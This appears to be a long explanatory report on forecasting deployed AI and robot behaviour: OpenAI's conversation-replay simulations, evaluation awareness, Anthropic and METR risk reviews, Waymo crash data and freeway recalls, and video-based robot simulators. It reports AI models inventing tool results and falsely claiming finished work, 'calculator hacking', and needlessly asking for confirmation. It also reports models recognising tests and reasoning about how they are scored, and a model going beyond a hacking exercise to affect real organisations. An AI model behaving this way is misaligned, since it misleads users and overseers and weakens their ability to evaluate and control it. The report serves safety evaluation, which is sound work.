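The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of content OpenAI disallows, such as harassment. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing the result of a web search.

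The easiest forecast to judge is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's older method, Challenging Prompts, tests each model on messages that made earlier models misbehave, and covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. Across three successive releases, the real rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92 percent), and the older tests did so in 7 (54 percent).

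The gap is large, but the sample is small. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where neither the old model nor the new one had failed any test, so the results did not indicate a direction of change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the older tests in 7. If smaller changes count too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

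Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Williams and colleagues measure the error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. They report that forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the forecast is 20 bad replies in 100,000, the real figure might well be 13 or 30, and occasionally 4 or 100. A helpline could use such a forecast to judge whether to expect a problem every day or every few months, but not to set a precise budget for complaints.

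### Predicting no change

A developer can also make a forecast without any simulation, by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues stated in advance that they expected to do better than this for GPT-5.4, and overall they did not. These are some of their figures, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
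|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Stating something its own reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 categories. It correctly forecast that misstatements about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from the old rate. But the scoring rule gives more weight to common behaviours and large errors, so the errors in the last two rows of the table cancelled out the gains.

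The simulation did best when rates had changed substantially. Its forecasts were more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that moved less, because its errors were often bigger than the change itself. A developer can't know beforehand which rates will move, so she can't use the simulation only where it works best.

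The worst forecast was for the behaviour in the last row, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". The model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had looked something up. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using the old rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only three.

To find the cause of the error, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations from after the release. An exact copy of the live service would have produced matching simulated and real rates. The rates for calculator hacking still differed widely, so a change in what users were asking could not explain most of the error. The simulated environment differed from the real one, and the researchers suspect this was mainly because they had run the model through different software from the live service.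 They have since fixed this. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The figures above come from forecasts that Williams and colleagues registered on 20 April 2026, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but they had not yet looked at the results. They had registered an earlier set on 6 March, before the model's release, and then improved the simulation. The March forecasts did not beat either the old rates or the older tests by a statistically significant margin. The April forecasts did beat the older tests, but only narrowly once the researchers had corrected an error that made those tests look worse.

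### Faults too rare to replay

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a simulation run afterwards on older conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. The researchers knew of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases, so the audit has passed one test, on a fairly common behaviour.

Developers are more likely to miss rare faults. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, they assumed they would notice any new misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times. A fault with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would occur about seven times in that sample, so they could miss it. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

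Jones and colleagues' extrapolation is meant for such cases, but it requires the developer to have thought of the behaviour and written a way to detect it. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the past conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the rate for the skewed sample. This would also miss a fault that appears only when users do something new, because the past conversations don't include what those users did.

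Agents that use tools are harder to test, because an unreleased model that replays a request to tidy up a folder may delete real files. Williams and colleagues therefore have a second language model imitate the tools. It has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only connections to outside services. The researchers tested this on coding sessions by OpenAI staff, asking a third model to pick the real session from a pair. The third model wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6 percent of the time without the extra access and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, about the rate expected from guessing.

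### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Charles Ofria's evolved programs had no understanding of tests, but they did something similar when they stopped replicating on receiving the test inputs. A language model can write in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial and that the examiner probably wants a refusal. If it then refuses, the developer may learn little about how the model will treat customers.

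Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of tests in three ways. They had separate copies of the model read finished conversations and classify each as a test or not. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how people are overseeing or scoring the model.

| | Tests written to detect misalignment | Real conversations |
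|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test | nearly 100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The copies mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file named "solution.py". Replayed conversations have few such clues because real users wrote them. The copies labelled 5.1 percent of the replays as tests, close to the 5.4 percent for real conversations. The other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. Some of the mistakes about real conversations are understandable, since those users were trying out the model or asking for homework help.

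This is good evidence that replays remove the most obvious signs of a test. It is weaker evidence that a new model will not detect a test, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own earlier conversations. An unreleased model has to continue from replies that another model wrote, and it might learn to recognise that. Two of the measures also depend on the model writing down what it has detected.

A dispute from October 2026 shows how evaluation awareness can make a good result ambiguous. The UK AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude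 Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they realised they were being tested. A deployer would expect the good behaviour to continue if it came from training, but could not count on it if the models were responding to the test.

### Evidence about catastrophic harm

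Developers can check a forecast of calculator hacking against real conversations within weeks, but they can't reasonably test a claim that their models will not cause a catastrophe by waiting to see whether one happens. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports such a claim with a chain of arguments. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and the company's tests of the current models. The report lists several weaknesses in the argument, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

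METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

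This last criticism is the most important for forecasting. If Anthropic's tests would have given much the same results for a dangerously misaligned model, good results barely change the odds that the model is dangerously misaligned. Limited capability is a better reason for confidence, but it will stop applying as new models become more capable.

An earlier review relied partly on a model's record in public use, which no developer has before release. In March, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the company's alignment tests, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was more confident in its conclusions because the model had by then been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

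Outsiders can check only what the developer shows them. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither. Anthropic was less open a few weeks later with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. It let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

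### What a deployer can do without the developer's logs

The helpline company has no access to ChatGPT's conversations, but it can read the developer's forecasts. The report OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 includes estimates of how often the model produces disallowed content on realistic user messages. These figures need careful reading. A poor score for hateful content in the same report came from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI permits. Williams and colleagues also left out conversations from business accounts and from companies that connect their own software to the model. A helpline would normally connect that way, so their rates describe a different group of users from the helpline's.

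Developers can also use public collections of conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their study with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors received free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to publication. They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. In 64 percent of comparisons between two models, forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which would misbehave less often, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

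An outside tester usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, although some forms of dishonesty are visible only there. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat's conversations all come from ChatGPT, so they may work less well for other developers' models. They are also old, so they probably include few of the long tasks people now give to agents.

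The company's own records are probably a better guide to its customers. If it has 20,000 past conversations, whether with staff or with an older chatbot, it can replay them with the new model and grade the replies, much as OpenAI does. If it finds no case of the model promising a refund that the company doesn't offer, the true rate could still be as high as about 15 in 100,000, by the same arithmetic as before. For a helpline that answers 50,000 messages a year, the company should plan for up to seven or eight false promises, and can decide whether it could afford to honour them.

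The helpline's small size also protects the company to some extent. A fault with a rate of 1 in 100,000 is almost certain to affect at least one of a developer's millions of users, but has only about a 39 percent chance of appearing in a year on this helpline. The company can reasonably spend most of its effort on common faults and the few rare ones that would be ruinous even once.

For those, it can follow Jones and colleagues and ask the riskiest questions many times each. When they estimated elicitation probabilities this way, they took 100 replies per question, and 500 for the behaviours that appeared least often. Doing this for 10,000 questions would take at least a million replies, which a small deployer may not want to pay for. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on questions that look safe, because the forecast uses only the highest probabilities.

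The company should repeat the replay whenever the developer updates the model, because GPT-5.4 misstated its tools' results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. If the company lets the model issue refunds itself, it will also need a simulated payment system so that the replay doesn't send anyone money. An equivalent replay for the cleaning robot would have to simulate the whole office, including how people react and chairs move when the robot does something different.

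## How well can a robot's performance be forecast before it enters the world?

OpenAI could replay real conversations with an unreleased model because a computer can store a conversation and present it again. But to repeat a test of the cleaning robot in a real office, someone has to put the chairs back, clean up any spills and restart the robot. Testing a full evening of cleaning also takes a full evening, and more computers can't shorten it. The result also depends on the office, since a robot that can handle one office's glass wall may not be able to handle another's.

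Robot arms work faster than cleaning robots but are still slow to test. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, write that measuring a policy that performs many tasks can take hundreds of thousands of real trials. They also write that real safety tests are often infeasible, because staging a dangerous scene can hurt someone or break the robot. Most studies run far fewer trials. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, ran 20 real trials for each policy they compared. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 27 to 73 percent.

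### The rule of three

A deployer often has a record with no failures in it and wants to know how much it proves. If a robot fails in a share p of its runs, independently each time, its chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, as with the robot that sometimes spilled its tank. If this chance is below 5 percent for some value of p, the clean record is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than that. The borderline value is where

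(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, a deployer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. For a limit of 0.1 percent, she needs 3,000 clean runs.

At one run per working evening, 300 runs take about 14 months and 3,000 take more than 11 years. Ten robots in ten offices could finish the 3,000 runs in 14 months, but the result would be an average across those offices, and performance in an eleventh might be quite different.

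Each failure during the test increases the number of runs needed to support the same limit:

| Failures during the test | Runs needed to support a failure rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The tester must choose a row before starting, because a tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 300 consecutive runs without a failure from almost any robot. Restarting is legitimate if the designer has changed the robot, since the earlier runs were on a different machine.

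### Miles without a driver

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US traffic killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles that people drove. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a developer would need

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

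Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. The random error in a count of k events is roughly 1.96/√k of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone, and would be left with some uncertainty whatever they did.

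A decade later, one commercial fleet has almost reached the smaller figure. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It publishes its crash rates beside an estimate for human drivers on the same kinds of street:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
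|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |

In the first row, Waymo's rate corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 at the human rate. Three is a small number, but the upper end of the 95 percent interval around Waymo's rate is only about 0.03, far below the human rate of 0.21. The row can't answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths, because it combines deaths with serious injuries. Their human death rate also covers all US roads, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

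This is Waymo's own analysis, and it depends on several adjustments. The company weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would fall to about 2.6, still nearly four times Waymo's.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists two limitations that the researchers acknowledged. Waymo did not operate driverless cars on freeways during the study, and freeways account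 for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo's cars also often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a collision.

Differences between cities matter as much to a forecaster as the averages. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, so a forecast for one city based on another's rate would have been off by a factor of 1.7 at most. Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies more, because the human rates differ so much between cities. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a different order for police-reportable crashes, with 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. None of the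 five areas has long, snowy winters, so the record is weaker evidence about cities that do.

The record also came too late to inform the decision to put the first cars on the road. Waymo describes these data as a check made afterwards and uses separate methods to judge whether its system is ready. The miles were driven over several years on changing software, including versions the company later recalled. A designer who wants a forecast before release needs a substitute that is easier to obtain than real miles or real evenings.

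### Simulators that generate video

A designer can run a robot's policy in a simulator, without the robot. Traditional simulators calculate the physics of objects that engineers have modelled one by one. This modelling is laborious and works poorly for cloth, liquids and people. Researchers have begun to use learned simulators instead, which are video models trained on recordings of robots at work to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each movement. Testers use this kind of world model to examine the robot, which need not have a world model itself.

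A simulated trial starts from an image of a real scene and an instruction. The policy uses the image to produce a short stretch of movement, and the video model generates the next images from that movement. The policy receives these as if they came from its cameras and produces its next movement. This loop continues until time runs out. A person or another AI model then watches the video and scores the result.

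Choromanski and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, adapted the company's Veo 2 video model in this way. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy that controls a two-armed robot at a table, on five tasks that included putting a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. They ran 80 combinations of scene and instruction in the simulator and on real robots, with some instructions misspelled or in another language. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and people graded it as a success or a failure. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were too low.

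A deployer cares more about conditions that differ from the training data. To create these, the researchers changed the starting picture with an image-editing model, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They then rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables and ran five of the policies there. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

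For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator correctly forecast that soft toys would matter least, a new background more, and a new object most. The correlation between forecast and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 means a perfect straight-line fit. With so few kinds of change to compare, that result could easily be partly luck. When Choromanski and colleagues compared policies, the forecasts worked best for backgrounds and soft toys, and less well for new objects, where every policy did badly and the differences between them were small.

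The videos also suggested why the robot failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, a familiar object. A designer can use this information to choose new training data even if the forecast success rate is wrong.

The same team used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. A language model proposed scenes containing a hazard, and a second check kept only those where the danger depended on how the robot moved. In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the simulated gripper touched the hand when instructed, "Quick, grab the red block!" In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers restaged both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. A simulator can be useful for this purpose even if its rates are inaccurate, because it only has to produce a warning that someone can then check safely.

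### Eight policies and a correlation of 0.989

People had to grade the videos in the Veo study. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) automated that step as well. It took starting images from RoboArena, a public benchmark that ranks robot policies by real trials, and ran eight of the benchmark's policies in a learned simulator for 30 seconds at a time. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the 4,186 resulting videos. The whole process took 100 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The average scores correlated at 0.989 with the real leaderboard.

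The result depends partly on the grading scale, which runs from 0 to 5 and gives credit for partial progress. If an object vanishes from the video just as the gripper touches it, the robot gets a 3, because the video model caused the failure. If the robot moves near the object without touching it, it gets a 2. This makes the ranking fairer, but a deployer can't work out from an average score of 3 how often the robot would finish the job. When Jeon and colleagues used the plain success rate instead, the correlation fell to 0.901. With only eight policies, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation is about 0.54 to 0.98. With a different grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was 0.944 for the scores and 0.876 for the success rate.

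The researchers also edited the starting images to show places such as a mine tunnel, an operating room and the inside of a spacecraft. The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard, which was the only comparison available because nobody had run the robots in such places. The simulated ranking therefore hardly changed when the surroundings did. If the best policy in a laboratory turned out to be the worst in a real mine, the simulator would have missed it, and this test would not have revealed the error.

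### What a high correlation leaves out

A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still give the wrong success rate for all of them. Suppose four policies succeed 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the time, and a simulator forecasts 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. The correlation between the forecasts and the true rates is 1, although every forecast is half the true rate. An office manager could rely on this simulator to choose the best of four robots, but it would mislead her about whether that robot was good enough.

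High correlations are also easier to get when the policies differ a lot. Yin and colleagues built 18 policies to span a wide range of success rates, and their simulator's forecasts had a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates. A designer more often has to choose between last month's policy and this month's, which may differ by only a few percentage points. A simulator's success at separating strong policies from weak ones is not much evidence that it can rank two policies that close. Jeon and colleagues found that their correlation rose as they added trials, but extra simulated trials can't remove an error that the simulator makes every time.

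An accurate average also doesn't mean that the simulator can predict a particular episode. If a robot succeeds in 6 of 10 scenes and the simulator forecasts 6 successes, the forecast rate is exactly right, but the simulator may have chosen the wrong scenes. In the worst case, it would be right about only 2 of the 10. If its forecast successes had no connection with the real ones, it would be right about 52 percent of the time on average. Jeon and colleagues show examples where a policy reaches for the wrong object both in the simulator and in reality, but a few chosen examples don't establish how often the two agree. Yin and colleagues compare how often each kind of failure, such as a missed grasp or a slip, occurs in simulation and in reality, and the shares broadly match. This comparison is more detailed than one of overall success rates, but it doesn't test whether the simulator predicts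 individual episodes correctly.

The episodes also last only eight or thirty seconds. That is long enough to pick up a cup, but the cleaning robot works for hours, and a cable it drags out of place may trip someone two hours later. Choromanski and colleagues describe generating consistent video of a minute or more from several cameras as an unsolved problem. In their simulator, objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

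### Simulators that imagine success

Some errors in learned simulators are systematic. Training videos usually show robots doing the job properly, so a video model learns from many examples of cups rising with the gripper and few of cups staying on the table. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, in which the gripper misses an object but the object rises anyway in the generated video. A policy that often misses would then get too high a score.

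When Yin and colleagues gave video models the recorded movements from real robot episodes, the most common error of the models trained on human-collected data was "hallucinated success", or predicting that the robot succeeded when it had failed. The researchers then had a robot play with objects on its own for up to eight hours at a time, following instructions generated by another AI model. Over 30 hours, the robot dropped, missed and knocked over many things, and a video model trained on these recordings predicted failures better. When the researchers used the model trained on human demonstrations as a simulator to improve a policy, the policy learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes, and the policy's real success rate fell.

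Li and colleagues tried to correct the bias without new recordings. They altered recorded movements so that the gripper ended up in a different place, had the video model predict what would happen, and penalised videos that looked physically impossible. Three people then inspected videos of 160 altered movements. The share showing an implausible interaction between robot and object fell from 48 percent before this extra training to 6 percent after it. Plausibility is a weaker standard than accuracy, however. A video in which a cup slips out of the gripper and one in which it stays put may both look plausible, and nobody had filmed the real outcome for comparison.

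The forecasts in the Veo study were too low, so simulators are not always too optimistic. A simulated object can vanish and make a good policy fail, or rise by itself and make a bad one succeed. Deployers need real trials to measure the direction and size of the error.

A deployer can measure a simulator's error by restaging some of the simulated scenes with the real robot. Suppose the robot succeeds in 50 percent of 1,000 simulated scenes, and the deployer restages 40 of them. In those 40, the robot succeeded 20 times in simulation but succeeds 26 times in reality, a difference of 15 percentage points. Adding that difference to the simulated rate gives a best estimate of 65 percent for all 1,000 scenes. This estimate is more precise than one from the 40 real trials alone only if the robot mostly succeeds and fails in the same scenes in reality as in simulation.

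### Sorting hazards with ISO 21448

All these tests cover scenes that somebody, or some program, has proposed. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles from 2022, gives engineers a way to keep track of the rest. It deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken, for example because a camera cannot see through fog or a driver misuses the system in a foreseeable way. Another standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed circuit. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Applied to the cleaning robot, the categories might look like this:

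| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A waste bin in the aisle, which the robot passes in every test | A clean glass door that the robot's software labels "open corridor" |
| Unknown | A new carpet that nobody has tested, on which the robot would work normally | Low sun on a freshly waxed floor, which nobody has thought of and which would blind the distance sensor |

Engineers can deal with a known unsafe scenario by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain. The office might put a sticker on the glass door. Engineers have to look for unknown unsafe scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving, and each one they find moves into the known row. The standard requires them to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not to find every unsafe scenario, which would be impossible in an open environment.

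By the rule of three, if a robot completes 300 representative evenings without meeting any new unsafe scenario, the chance of meeting one on a given evening is probably below 1 percent. This limit covers all unknown scenarios combined, including those nobody could have named. But it holds only if somebody would have noticed each unsafe scenario when it occurred. For example, if the robot was briefly blinded while nobody was in its way, the log may show a clean run.

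Simulation is less useful for this purpose because its scenes are not a random sample of what will happen in the office. A thousand simulated evenings without a surprise may only mean that the scene generator didn't produce the situations that would cause one. Simulation does help designers find particular hazards, such as the hand beside the red block, and remove them before the robot is used around people.

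### Experiments in the field

Schiaffonati argues that designers often can't know exactly how a robot will behave until they try it in the field. Her example is a team of robots searching a damaged building for victims after a gas leak. The designers can fit long-range sensors, which make the robots slow, or short-range sensors, which leave them faster. They can't work out beforehand which type of sensor will help the robots find more victims in that building.

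In 2022 she thought it almost impossible to predict what a robot will do in a new setting without experimenting there. The learned simulators are evidence against the strongest version of this claim, since one of them forecast which changes to a table would cause the most trouble. Choosing between two sets of sensors is also a ranking problem, so a simulator is suited to it. But the simulator would need images of the inside of the damaged building, which the designers can get only by sending something in. Even for a few tables, it took more than 1,600 real trials to find out how far the forecasts could be trusted.

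Schiaffonati proposes calling such trials "explorative experiments." In a laboratory experiment, scientists choose the factors to study and hold the others fixed. Nobody can do this in a real building because the designers don't yet know which factors matter. They put the robot in place, watch it, and use what they learn to improve it. The experimenters are often the people who built the robot, so they lack the independence that scientists try to maintain. A deployer can provide some of that independence by deciding before the trial what counts as a failure and keeping her own count.

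If early use is an experiment, the people nearby are its subjects, so Schiaffonati adopts sixteen ethical conditions that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel drew up for experimental technologies. Several are tasks for the deployer. She should first learn what she can by other means, such as laboratory tests. During the trial she should monitor the robot, be able and willing to stop it, and limit the harm it can do, for instance with soft outer parts. She should also increase the scale gradually, which for the search robots could mean starting in small buildings without victims. Someone must be clearly responsible for each of these tasks, and the people affected should know about the trial and be able to withdraw.

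In the office, the robot might first clean one empty storey on Sundays, then work on weekday evenings with the night porter beside it, and only later run alone. Staff can agree to this or ask for the robot to be kept out of their corner, but visitors can't agree in advance, so the robot needs a light or a sound to make its presence obvious. Schiaffonati suggests the same for disaster victims, who can't give consent either.

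The manager can use the number of clean runs to help decide when to move to the next stage. Twenty evenings without a failure are evidence only that the porter fails on fewer than about 14 percent of evenings. That may be enough if the likely failure is a missed corridor, but not if it is a collision with someone carrying hot coffee. In that case she would want many more clean evenings, or a speed limit that makes collisions harmless. If the designer sends a new version of the policy, or someone rearranges the office desks, she can no longer count all of those evenings as evidence.

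## What have systems in use done that their operators did not expect?

Once the office robot cleans alone every evening, its deployer will learn about many of its faults from incidents, such as a complaint about a soaked desk. Incident reports are good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often it does, because nobody files a report when the robot cleans the floor without trouble. For each incident, it helps to ask what the operator already knew, and whether they were surprised by the kind of event or only by when and where it happened. A deployer who expects spills can put down mats even if she can't predict which night one will happen.

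### Closed freeway lanes in the spring

Waymo designs, owns and runs its robotaxis, so one company has the designer's code, the deployer's knowledge of the streets and the operator's live data. Firms failing to share information with each other therefore can't explain why its cars do things it didn't expect. Waymo also has to report safety defects to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These reports count as recalls even if a software update fixes the defect without the car going to a workshop.

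Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, lists the first problems in April 2026. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

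On 18 May, seven Waymo robotaxis around San Francisco drove between cones closing off freeway lanes and entered active construction zones. Waymo said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A Bay Area couple said their robotaxi had sped through such a zone with police following, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

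The cars did much the same dangerous thing in both months, but not always for the same reason. A better list of planned closures helps a car that misses a sign, but does little for one that detects the cones but gives them lower priority than some other hazard. Avoiding hazards and staying out of closed lanes are both sensible rules, but the software weighed them against each other wrongly. Someone who tested each rule separately could have missed this, just as someone who inspects the layers of a hybrid robot one at a time can miss a problem in how they interact.

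Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It started updating the cars on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

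### The November recalls

Waymo cars began driving into closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports the main figures from recall 26E086, the company's next filing on the problem. There were eight entries between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or an injury.

On 6 November, Waymo released a software update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to passages of the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three of its cars drove into lanes that workers had marked off with cones. Cars had driven through the same kind of marking in May, before the update.

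California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. If both dates are right, those three are among the filing's first eight, and the entries of 9 November are a separate group.

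The department's other example was a car that came upon a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 on 6 November. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that highway patrol cars create a traffic break by turning on their lights and weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while a crew clears debris or an accident ahead. The Waymo tried to get past, moving briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

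Waymo's June update had included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A moving line of patrol cars on an open freeway might not look like a construction zone. The update doesn't show whether Waymo's engineers had considered traffic breaks, but police in California use them regularly, so anyone listing the hazards of the state's freeways could have included them.

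By 17 November, Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals. The freeway recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Some press reports gave 3,871, the number from the July filing. As an interim remedy, Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent one.

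Waymo described the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology. It attributed the freeway events to unusual circumstances and pointed out that nobody had been hurt. Although a closed lane may well be unusual on any one trip, Waymo's cars make more than half a million trips a week, so the fleet should expect to encounter closed lanes constantly wherever it uses freeways. The company had known since April that its cars could enter them. By November the kind of event was familiar, but Waymo still had no way to tell which closures its cars would wrongly enter.

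According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the DMV will not lift the ban until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles within their operational design domain. Waymo had declared freeways part of that domain, but the entries are evidence that some freeway conditions lay outside the valid operating range, where people can reliably predict that the cars will be safe.

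Waymo's low crash rate was a poor guide to this unexpected behavior, because it doesn't include cases where a car enters a closed lane without hitting anything.

### Cars that stopped and then moved too soon

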